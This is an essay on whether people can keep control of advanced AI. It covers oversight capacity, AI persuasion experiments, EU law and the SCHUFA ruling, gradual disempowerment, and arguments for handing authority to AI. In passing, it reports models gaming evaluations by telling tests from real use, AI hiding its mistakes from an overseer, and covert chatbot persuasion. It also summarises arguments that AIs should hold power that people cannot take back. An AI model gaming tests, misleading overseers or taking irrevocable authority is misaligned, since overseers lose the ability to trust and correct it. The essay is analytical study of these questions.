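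Experts can also sense when to trust an AI in their own field. *SciPredict* (2026) tested language models on predicting the results of experiments in the natural sciences. The models were more accurate on questions that human experts had rated as easier and more feasible to predict, whereas the models' own confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Expert ratings may stop being useful once AI systems routinely answer questions that experts consider hopeless, because a rating of "too hard to predict" would no longer suggest that the AI is likely to be wrong.

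### Relying on the AI's account of its work

An overseer who can't predict what an AI will do may still be able to inspect what it has done, but this is getting harder even for specialists. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which the UK AI Security Institute published in December, reports that frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, are becoming harder to oversee.

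Most overseers see much less than the Institute's researchers do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that users often can't keep up with an agent's work in real time, and that developers build agents to show their processing in whatever form suits the agent. The admissions officer will probably read a summary that the AI wrote.

A check is useful to the extent that its result changes when something is wrong. Suppose an officer reviews an AI's recommendations about applicants, and one in twenty is bad. The AI's summary looks reassuring for every good recommendation and for 90% of the bad ones, because whatever caused its mistake about the applicant usually also keeps it from noticing the mistake. A reassuring summary then lowers the chance that a recommendation is bad from 5% to about 4.5%. A reassuring result from an independent source that missed only a fifth of the bad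 ones, such as a call to the applicant's school, would lower it to about 1%. Rereading the summary would not help the officer because the missing information isn't in it, which is the main reason effort can't fully make up for a lack of independent evidence.

AI systems' accounts of themselves are more informative for some systems and tasks than for others. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before they tried. All were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. An overseer could learn something from such estimates if she corrected for the overconfidence. She couldn't make that correction if the AI had something to gain from hiding its mistakes, because it could then give its most reassuring accounts when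 she most needed a warning.

Many AI systems write out a series of steps, called a reasoning text, before giving an answer, but readers often misjudge how those steps led to it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered 50 multiple-choice questions about which steps in such texts had influenced which others. They got 29% right on average, barely better than guessing, and nobody reached half. A background in science, frequent use of AI and long deliberation made no difference. Willingness to try was therefore not enough for these participants to learn how the model had reached its answer. They might still have been able to judge whether the answer was right, which is often all an overseer needs, but they would have had to use information from outside the text.

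### When the AI influences what people want

The admissions officer may not understand the policy, but she knows what kind of class she wants. Her goals are the only thing she contributes that the AI can't work out better than she can, unless it also helps to form them.

α, the measure of agreement in Aghion and Tirole's model, can rise in two ways. The AI can learn to propose what the overseer wants, or she can come to want what it proposes. Either way, the record is of an attentive overseer who approves nearly everything and is happy with the results. In the second case she is as motivated as ever, but her motivation no longer affects what the AI does. If she had started with different goals, the AI would have changed those too, and the university would have admitted the same class.

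People's goals are shaped by parents, colleagues and newspapers, and political campaigns spend large sums trying to change them. An AI would be a new kind of influence if it shaped people's goals more strongly than these do and also proposed the decisions that people judge by those goals.

Experiments now give quite clear evidence of how strongly AI can persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in a sample of 19,145 people that leading models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, in which AI systems and people competed to win over strangers on British policy questions in typed conversations of about 14 minutes. The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of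 them world champions, who helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more and replying faster. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had since trained against it. The AI also raised more money than professional fundraisers. When people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

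Most of this wore off, so one conversation did not give many people a lasting new goal. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

People also agreed to have these conversations and could see that the other side was arguing for something. An AI trying to influence its overseer might be less open about it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this by building a chatbot and paying 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one version argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. At the end, some users of the ordinary version had a single,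 openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for basic income by 1 percentage point, while one open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although a more sensitive scale did detect a small effect. Four in ten people with the covert version never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. That explains only part of the result, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the message was still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it.

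This is reassuring about a company that wants to shift the views of millions of people who mostly ask about recipes and travel, but less so about an overseer. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid the same users to discuss social media with the chatbot, and instructed the chatbot to present it favourably to half of them. The instructions moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight weeks of occasional remarks, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. The difference is that the users had brought up the subject themselves. An officer who asks an AI how to weigh grades against hardship also brings up the subject herself, perhaps every day.

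No experiment has yet tested frequent, voluntary consultation over months between an overseer and an assistant that has earned her trust. The basic-income study found no sign that covert influence built up over time, but it tested only passing mentions. The experiments also measured opinions about policies, and a person's deeper goals may be more stable than her view of a payment scheme she had rarely thought about.

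An AI's influence could weaken human control without changing anyone's mind. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI about housing, immigration and the economy left people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and that attempts to strengthen their views failed. Doubt is healthy if the earlier confidence was misplaced, but an overseer who doubts her own view is less likely to overrule an AI that always seems sure.

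### How people steer experts they cannot match

The best reply is that people already control things they don't understand. A violinist with a damaged wrist knows far less about surgery than her surgeon, but she can tell him that she would rather live with some pain than lose movement in her fingers. She can also ask a second surgeon whether the operation is necessary and find out how earlier patients fared. Shareholders direct firms and ministers direct engineers in much the same way. Requisite variety is compatible with this because it applies to the whole arrangement, including the surgeons, and not to the patient's own knowledge. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise say that delegation need not end human agency as long as people keep effective decision rights, ways to replace what they rely on, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

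If this reply holds for AI, the experiments on prediction and inspection matter much less than they seem to. The lunar-lander students needed to know the AI's success rate, not understand how it flew. So it is worth checking whether the admissions officer would have each thing the violinist relies on.

The violinist can state what she wants in a sentence, and she will know whether she got it. "Admit the best class" is harder to specify and to check. Whoever writes the policy has to decide how much a bereavement excuses a bad term, or whether a talented but idle student should get in ahead of a diligent one. These are choices about ends, though they look like technical details. A surgeon also makes some choices like this, but only a few per patient, and he can ask about them. An AI that drafts a whole policy may make thousands. The officer can steer only the ones she hears about, and she relies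 on the AI to recognise which ones she would care about.

A second AI adviser is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two systems each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree in 82% of cases, and when they agree they are wrong only about 1% of the time. The officer can accept those answers and concentrate on the remaining 18%. If the systems make exactly the same errors, they always agree and are wrong 10% of the time, so the second adds only unwarranted confidence. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are wrong in about 6% of the cases where they agree. The errors of systems that learned from similar data by similar methods could easily be this correlated or more.

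When the advisers disagree, somebody has to decide between them, and the results of the persuasion experiments are discouraging. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the facts in their conversations and found that people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's feeling that the persuader had lied. The number of claims each kind of persuader made predicted its persuasiveness very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. If two AI systems argued in front of the officer, she might side with the one that said more. This worry is partly answered by the fact that the persuaders in these experiments had no opponent. A rival with the same knowledge could point out the false claims, and the officer would then have to judge a specific dispute about one fact instead of the general impression left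 by forty claims. The experiments don't show how well that would work.

Judging by results is probably the strongest part of the reply, because it demands the least from the overseer. The results must arrive soon enough to act on, be observable to her, and come from cases similar to future ones. Surgery meets these conditions fairly well. Admissions meets them less well, since the careers of this year's students will take decades to unfold. A one-off decision, such as how to redesign a pension system, has no track record.

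An AI's record can also mislead in ways a surgeon's seldom does. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A success rate from tests is then weaker evidence of how the system will behave when the officer relies on it. Records from actual use are better evidence, but by the time they exist, she has already been relying on the system.

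In some ways, an AI is easier to check than a human expert, because an overseer can run tests that no surgeon would accept. The officer could give the AI the same file a hundred times with the name changed, or run it on ten years of old applications whose outcomes she knows. She can also ask a fresh copy of the system to criticise a recommendation without saying who made it, although the copy will tend to make the same errors as the original. Someone who used these methods well might know more about how her AI behaves than most patients learn about their doctors.

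But the violinist also relies on other surgeons, though she hardly has to think about it. They trained her surgeon, examined him, work next to him and would notice if his patients kept coming back. She controls him largely through these people, who know as much as he does. If an AI system knows more than every human in its field, only other AI systems can do that job. Whether the officer is in control then depends on whether those systems are independent of the first one and of each other, which she can't settle by caring more or reading more closely.

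This counts against the claim that motivation alone sustains control. A person can be as willing as possible and still be unable to tell a good policy from a bad one, or her own goals from ones the AI has given her. Her willingness is much more useful earlier, while people can still check most of what AI systems do. At that stage she can still write down what she wants before she asks for advice, insist on a second opinion from a different developer's system, and refuse to hand over decisions whose results she will never see.

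## What makes institutions act on what people decide?

Suppose the admissions officer gets past these difficulties. She understands the AI's policy well enough to see that it treats some applicants unfairly, and she rejects it. She now needs standing, because her decision changes nothing unless the university acts on it.

An institution may act on someone's decision because the law obliges it to, or because it needs that person's cooperation. If the university ignored its admissions officer, a regulator might fine it, or she might resign and leave nobody who could do her job. Progress in AI threatens the second reason more directly than the first. Parliaments can still give overseers legal rights, but a university that can run admissions without her would lose little if she resigned.

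### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. In the European Commission's text of the Act, Article 14 requires the supplier to enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand and monitor the system, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Overseers must also be able to override the output and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

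Competence and training are forms of capacity, and authority is a form of standing. Support could be capacity if it means enough time, or standing if it means a manager's backing. Of the four overseers who never intervened, these rules exclude the forbidden one, whose dean ordered her to approve everything, but not the indifferent one. She can finish the training, hold the authority and understand automation bias, and still approve every file without reading it.

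Laws can regulate conditions that affect how much people check, such as workload or whether staff are penalised for overriding the system, though they can't make anyone care. The two articles mostly leave these conditions to the organisation. They are stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Even when it applies, each checker may leave the work to the other, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

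Some organisations will probably meet the requirements only on paper. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reports in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies tend to assume an organisational chart proves they have human oversight. A chart shows who has formal control, but not whether they use it.

Neither article applies yet. A 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as education, employment and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The admissions tool is in the first group.

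### A score that was already a decision

European data protection law already protects the people a decision affects. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for an organisation to avoid this rule by leaving the final decision to somebody else.

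SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan. After it sent negative information about a woman known as OQ to a lender, the lender turned her down. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to say which factors it used or how it weighted them, because these were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

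The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application if the score was low. The judges also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

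Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The safeguards must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. The Court left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid authorisation.

The ruling comes close to a legal test of effective control because it is based on what determines the outcome rather than who signs it. The result depends on a factual finding about how banks used the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The test is practical because nobody had to prove that a bank clerk was careless. But, like the admissions officer's record, it can't distinguish rubber-stamping from careful agreement. And if human intervention is the remedy for an automated decision, the person who intervenes may rubber-stamp it too.

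### A veto unused since 1708

A legal power can last for centuries after it stops having any effect. In Britain, a bill becomes law only when the monarch agrees to it. UK Parliament's *Royal Assent* explains that the monarch still has the right to refuse, but last did so in 1708, and that assent is now a formality.

In 1708 the monarch could still veto bills. The House of Lords Journal for 11 March records that Queen Anne came to Parliament and approved eleven bills, including one that let her detain suspected conspirators. She refused a twelfth, which would have organised the militia in Scotland. The clerk announced this with the customary phrase "La Raine se avisera", meaning that the Queen would think about it. She then told Parliament she had heard that morning that a French fleet had sailed north from Dunkirk carrying the Pretender, a rival claimant to her throne. The Journal gives no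 reason for the refusal, but this news may have made her unwilling to arm a Scottish militia.

Her successors still had the legal right but could no longer use it in practice. Public Law for Everyone's *1,000 words* (2021) attributes this to constitutional conventions, which determine what usually happens and what should happen, whatever the law permits. In 1972, Alan McWhirter argued that Queen Elizabeth II should refuse assent to the bill that took Britain into what became the European Union. The University of Sydney's *Constitutional monarchy and royal assent for government bills* (2019) describes how the government drafted its reply. The first draft said that by convention she could not refuse a bill that both houses had passed and ministers advised her to approve. The Lord Chancellor's Office then pointed out that ministers don't advise the monarch on assent. It was part of the Queen's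 routine paperwork, so nobody presented it to her as a choice.

A monarch may have strong views on a bill and the knowledge to judge it, and so have both motivation and capacity. She could refuse assent, but officials, judges and soldiers would probably side with Parliament in the crisis that followed. On the conditional account, her power to block a bill is doubtful, because she might well fail if she tried.

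David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks something similar could happen to people in general. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he asks how kings with absolute power became figureheads. He fears people will become a "useless head of state" in a machine economy they don't understand.

The comparison is imperfect because English kings lost their power partly by force. Their opponents executed Charles I in 1649 and drove out James II in 1688, which gave later monarchs a good reason to yield quietly. The closest AI equivalent might be a violent takeover in one place followed by peaceful surrender elsewhere. Royal power also passed to other people, and eventually to an elected parliament, so most of the population gained from the monarch's loss. Still, the history shows that someone can keep a veto, a palace and a large income for three hundred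 years without deciding which laws pass.

### Why institutions have needed people

Duvenaud co-wrote the best-known argument that ordinary people could lose their leverage in this way (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that large institutions serve people's interests for two reasons. People steer them explicitly, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they do badly if they neglect people too much. Kulveit and colleagues call this second influence implicit and suspect that it matters more. It is hard to notice because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI removes the dependence, people will still vote and shop, but institutions will have less reason to respond, even if no AI system rebels.

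**The economy.** Companies mostly make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money from working. Consumer spending is about 70% of American GDP, and workers' pay has been around 60% of GDP for more than a century. Workers can also go on strike or refuse to join an industry they consider harmful. Once AI can do the work, strikes no longer stop production, and an industry can run without people willing to join it. Consumers can still choose between products, but they account for less of the demand that companies compete to meet.

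This could happen while people get richer. Suppose people account for 70% of spending. If the economy grows tenfold and their spending doubles, they can buy twice as much, but their share of spending falls to 14%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that prosperity could hide it. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

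Companies may supervise AI less closely and replace workers with it even if they want neither outcome. Those that insist on close human supervision may lose customers to faster rivals, and employers face payroll taxes and safety rules for human workers that don't apply to AI. Workers also become easier to replace if they expect a skill to become worthless, because fewer of them will spend years learning it.

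**The state.** Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that depends on taxing skilled workers has to educate them and keep them reasonably willing to pay. Kulveit and colleagues contrast such governments with rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or similar sources and can be less responsive to their citizens. If most tax revenue came from AI companies, other states might become more like rentier states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this danger the "intelligence curse".

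Rentier states are better evidence about political influence than about poverty. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens receive considerable benefits from oil money but have little say in government. Norway has a great deal of oil too, but remains a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such income if they exist before it arrives. But Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes, so it isn't evidence of what would happen if a state needed neither.

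A government's need for soldiers and police may constrain it more than its need for taxes. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the families they come from risks losing their loyalty. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both limits, and could let a government stop a protest before it began. Officials can also apply a harsh rule leniently, and automating their work would weaken that limit too. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems that a government successfully controls won't build rival power bases or object on grounds of conscience, which makes them attractive to a government that wants obedience.

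Elections could continue throughout, with politicians making the final decisions but asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. Duvenaud expects voters to keep electing candidates who promise to keep humans in charge, but he thinks competition with other countries will prevent those candidates from doing so. He also thinks governments would restrict protest once millions of unemployed people had time for it, since governments would no longer need people to move about freely for work. Wiblin sees a tension in people losing political freedom just when they were most able to cause trouble. Duvenaud agrees, and thinks their ability to cause trouble is why governments would crack down.

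**Culture.** Kulveit and colleagues describe ideas, customs and art as spreading from person to person, with good or bad effects on those who adopt them. Until now, ideas have needed people to hold them and pass them on. A creed that ruined its followers tended to die out with their community, which limited the harm it could do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which criticizes other parts of the argument, accepts this point and adds that culture has had to keep people economically productive and therefore alive. If AI systems can create ideas, pass them on and form part of the audience, an idea could spread without benefiting people.

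Their early example is "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, and people spread it because they found it interesting, so the example shows only that a pattern can pass easily between AI systems once people have published it.

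Culture is the most speculative of the three cases. Relative disempowerment in culture could even feel like a golden age. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but little influence on the states around them. Large amounts of AI-made material also may not change what people believe. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot's passing remarks over eight weeks barely changed its users' views.

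### How losses spread

These institutions can keep each other in check, as when governments regulate companies and newspapers criticise governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can also spread from one institution to another through the same connections. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to influence both legislation and public attitudes. An AI company whose income depends on replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising in favour of replacing more of them, then spend the extra profit on more lobbying and advertising.

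Their more original point is that a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another.

| Remedy | What it protects | New weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The government taxes AI profits and gives everyone an income | People's ability to buy what they need | People depend on the state for money, while it no longer depends on them for taxes |
| The government regulates AI-made media | People's beliefs and values | Officials gain influence over what voters think of them |
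| Voters get more direct power over the government | The state's responsiveness | Policy depends more on public opinion, which AI may shape |

The first row is the most troubling because a guaranteed income is a common answer to mass unemployment. People who now fund the state would depend on it for income, so they would lose leverage over the state while it gained leverage over them. Duvenaud adds that they might begin to see each other as rivals. If the total amount paid out were fixed, each group could get more only by persuading the government that another group deserved less. He concedes that everyone might instead campaign together for a larger total.

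*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process starts with culture, because people govern the economy and the state using values they learn from culture. It seems at least as likely to start with the economy, where companies already have a direct financial reason to replace people. The order matters for deciding what to protect first, but there is little evidence about which comes first. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much popular content people still produce.

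### Would aligned AI systems protect people?

If AI systems reliably served their users, voters and shareholders could ask them whether a proposed change would leave people powerless, and would presumably reject it if the answer was yes. People usually want to keep the power they have, so this protection wouldn't require much public spirit. AI could also give more people a voice. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that aligned systems could represent people in public debates and lawmaking that affect them when they lack the capacity to follow these themselves.

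This is a strong objection to any version of the argument in which people lose power because they don't notice, but a weaker one to versions in which they lose it through competition. Suppose two equally large companies each tell an AI to make them grow, and one also insists that people stay in charge. If the company without this requirement grows by 10% a year and human control slows the other to 9%, the slower company will still have 39% of their combined size after fifty years. If human control slows it to 5%, it will have 9%. So a lot depends on how much human control slows growth. Customers or governments may be willing to pay for human control if the slowdown is small, but with a large one, even a well-advised company may have to choose between control and survival, unless a law or agreement binds its rivals too.

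People can also keep control with little sacrifice if they leave the daily decisions to AI but retain the right to spend the profits and replace the management. Some critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* think this would happen, and that the paper hasn't explained why owners would lose the money as well as the work. They have a point, but it depends on owners' rights continuing to be honored.

An adviser also can't give leverage to someone who has none. It might correctly tell a citizen that her vote is losing its force and that only reforming the whole state would restore it. She would need millions of other people to act with her. AI could help them organise, but only if its developer or government let it work against powerful interests, including those of the developer or government itself.

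### Can ownership and law outlast usefulness?

Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies treat many of them well. They live on savings and state pensions, they vote, and the law protects their property from people who are younger and stronger. If everyone owned shares in the AI economy, people of all ages might live this way. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly predicts that people will "retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI", and presents politics as the remedy for the kinds of disempowerment that redistribution can't fix.

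Pensioners are a counterexample to the idea that people count only while they are useful. But they live among younger people who work, love them and expect to grow old themselves, including the officials who pay pensions and the police who protect savings. If AI did all such work, much of that support would disappear, and nobody has tested whether the law would still protect people without it.

Owning capital may also fail to keep people in control. Duvenaud points out that before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the new entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Millidge (2025), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, explains that factories earned higher returns than land and were much easier to expand, so industrialists who started with less soon overtook the landowners.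 He expects AI to create new kinds of capital in the same way.

The old owners can lose most of their share of wealth even if nobody takes anything from them. Suppose landowners hold 90% of all wealth and industrialists hold 10%. Land grows in value by 2% a year and industry by 10%, and both groups reinvest in what they already own. After fifty years, the landowners are 2.7 times as rich as before, but their share has fallen to 17%. They could have prevented that fall by buying factories. People today can buy shares in AI companies more easily than a duke could buy into a cotton mill, but only if those companies sell shares to the public and people have savings to invest.

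Duvenaud is unsure about this part of the argument. He calls it plausible that people will keep collecting a small share of the economy's income forever, since keeping them alive would be very cheap. He worries about a later stage, when growth has made land or energy scarce again and human owners look wasteful. By then, their property would depend on the goodwill of AI systems that could use it more productively.

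Even secure property may bring income without much control, as a constitutional monarch's estates do. Aghion and Tirole observed that shareholders have little control over their boards, and people who own an economy run by AI could easily have even less control over it.

### How much control did people have before?

Some critics doubt that ordinary people have much control to lose. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out that free and fair elections have always coexisted with great inequalities of wealth and power, and calls it "delusional" to expect democratic institutions to restrain AI companies. Even presidents and chief executives often do what their institutions require. If these critics are right, AI might only reveal how little most people's decisions already mattered.

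Kulveit and colleagues can accept much of this, because they think being needed has protected people more than voting has. Duvenaud goes further and attributes democracy to competition between states, which gained stronger armies and economies by educating their citizens and giving them rights. He says states have treated people well "because they've needed us", and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed".

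Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold what others need, and usually only if many of them do so together. Slave owners needed their slaves, but that did not make slaves' lives good or give them control. A worker who can join a strike has some control over her employer. An employer may also feed his workers well because healthy workers produce more, but this common interest gives them no control.

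What Kulveit and colleagues call implicit influence includes both, but only the first is a form of control. Losing the second could make people's lives much worse without reducing their control. The first also depends on motivation, since a union whose members would never strike has no more effect than an overseer who would never reject a recommendation. So the people with the most control to lose are those who are organised and willing to act, which is much truer of some workforces and electorates than others.

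### When a few people keep control

The people who own or govern AI systems could keep a great deal of control while most others lose theirs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If so, the first people to lose influence would lose it to other people.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that the focus on whether humans can control AI has obscured the older problem of who controls the people in charge. Owners and rulers have always needed workers and soldiers. If AI ends this mutual dependence, the elite will have less reason to pay for public schools or a basic income. They will also gain new leverage, because a company whose AI runs much of a country's economy could threaten to withdraw it, as workers threaten to strike.

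Carvalho presents this catastrophe as unlikely but possible. The threat to withdraw AI would be much weaker if competitors could build equivalent systems cheaply, which is why he considers competition policy a critical tool. Cheap AI would do less to make rulers depend on soldiers again, because a government could automate its army no matter who supplied the software.

Such a society might still appear to be under human control. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a scale of human agency from 0 to 1, and note that a score does not show how influence is distributed among people. A country in which a hundred people made every important decision could score well. Those hundred might be highly motivated, fully informed and able to switch off any system they chose, while everyone else would be in the position of the forbidden overseer.

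The few would also have more reason to stay interested, because more would depend on their decisions. Someone who owns a tenth of an AI company gains a lot by catching a bad decision, while a single voter among fifty million has almost no chance of changing the result. If votes have less effect, voters have even less reason to form a view. Many of the players without authority in Fehr and colleagues' experiment likewise stopped trying. Public apathy could be a consequence of losing control as well as a cause of it, and appealing to civic duty won't do much to motivate people whose decisions can be ignored.

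Control by a few people may not remain human control for long. Millions of managers, officials and officers now share the work of checking what large institutions do. If a hundred people replaced them all, each would have far more to check and would approve most of it unread, as overloaded superiors do.

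## Should people go on steering if an AI would decide better?

People who warn that humanity could lose control of AI usually assume that humanity should keep control. In autumn 2026 the AI industry began to argue publicly about whether it should. Some people in and around the leading companies favour handover, or giving AI lasting authority over the direction of society, if the AI is benevolent and decides better than people do.

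The best-known defence of handover is "Against Against Handover", an October 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Handoverists still put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs in control may serve them best. Parekh also reports an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of this view, and that the share is larger among core staff inside them. The estimate is rough, since Teslo had been in San Francisco for only a few weeks.

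### Three kinds of transfer

The dispute often uses one word for three different things that people might give an AI.

| What people give the AI | Example | How they could take it back |
|---|---|---|
| A task | The AI designs a cancer drug | Reject the drug, or give the next one to somebody else |
| A revocable power | The AI manages hospital waiting lists under a law that parliament can repeal | Repeal the law and run the lists another way |
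| Authority for good | The AI makes and enforces the laws, including those on its own powers | They can't, unless the AI agrees |

The first two are delegation, and the third is handover. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) draws a similar line in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, writing that AI could do much of society's work and take part in its culture without a handoff, which would also require people to give AIs control of the legal system. That seems right, because people use the law to withdraw the other powers.

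A revocable power can also become permanent without anyone deciding it should, if people lose the skill or leverage to take it back. For example, the hospital law might still be open to repeal long after everyone who could run the waiting lists had retired.

### The state as a service

One argument for handing decisions over to an AI treats the state as a service provider, which people may automate like any other. People want safe streets, fair courts and pensions paid on time, and few care who does the work. If an AI could do all of it better, insisting on human officials would be like insisting on human telephone operators. A defender can add that most citizens never meet the officials who decide their cases and have almost no influence over them, so they would lose little if an AI took over.

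But someone who hires a plumber knows what she wants, can tell whether she got it, and can hire another. A state also decides what people are entitled to, such as how large pensions should be and who pays for them, and it has police to enforce its decisions. An AI can pay out pensions as a service, but if it also decides who deserves one and nobody can dismiss it, it is a ruler, though it may be a good one. It could learn what people want in much more detail than any election reveals, but people want incompatible things, so somebody still has to decide whose wishes to deny.

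Alexander describes five versions of handover, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Kemalism is the ideology of Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Army officers who saw themselves as guardians of Kemalism overthrew several elected governments there. In political theory, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. President Claude, named after Anthropic's AI model, suggests a single AI in executive office, and Parliament of Angels suggests several benevolent AIs sharing power.

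The fifth version goes furthest. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) thinks this is the version Alexander prefers.

Parekh places the five on a slider that starts at today's human control. The slider doesn't show whether people could reverse their choice. An AI president might have enormous power and still lose the next election. An AI night watchman might do very little but be impossible to remove, because it would control the use of force, so people would be handing over control to the watchman but not to the president.

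### Better at choosing goals

The service argument doesn't settle whether people or the AI should choose society's goals. Bentham's Bulldog argues that the AI should. Evolution shaped humans without regard to morality, whereas developers can build AIs to be good, so there is less of a limit on how compassionate or scrupulous an AI could become. AIs could also be much more intelligent than people, and fast enough to manage dangers that leave people no time to deliberate. Bentham's Bulldog would already prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to hold the office.

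These AIs would reflect on moral questions and sometimes depart from what people now believe. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future without such guidance would have less than a tenth of the value of one based on a compromise among reasonable moral views, and that the compromise future would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible one. If so, people who insisted on staying in charge would lose more than 99% of the possible value. These guesses depend on contested views in ethics, such as how much good it does to create vast numbers of happy digital minds.

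Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that this would disenfranchise people by arguing that representative democracy is already a kind of handoff. Voters give power to politicians, and giving it to wise AIs could be better still. But voters can remove politicians. Bentham's Bulldog recommends giving digital minds political rights as one route to a handoff, which would make it very difficult for people to vote AIs out of power. If 8 billion people shared the vote with 72 billion digital minds, people would have a tenth of the votes. A company with enough computers might also be able to create as many voters as it needed.

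Bentham's Bulldog has two further replies. The first is that if digital minds can be wronged, permanent human rule might disenfranchise far more beings than a handoff would. This is a serious point for anyone who thinks AI systems could have interests of their own, but it supports giving them a share of power rather than all of it. The second is that humans could keep the resources near Earth and let AIs direct the rest of space. This would leave people with a great deal, if the AIs kept to the agreement once they were much stronger than humans.

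Bentham's Bulldog would hand power over only to AIs that meet six conditions, including strong evidence of alignment, a record of good low-stakes decisions and a willingness to revise their values. None of the conditions requires that people be able to take the power back.

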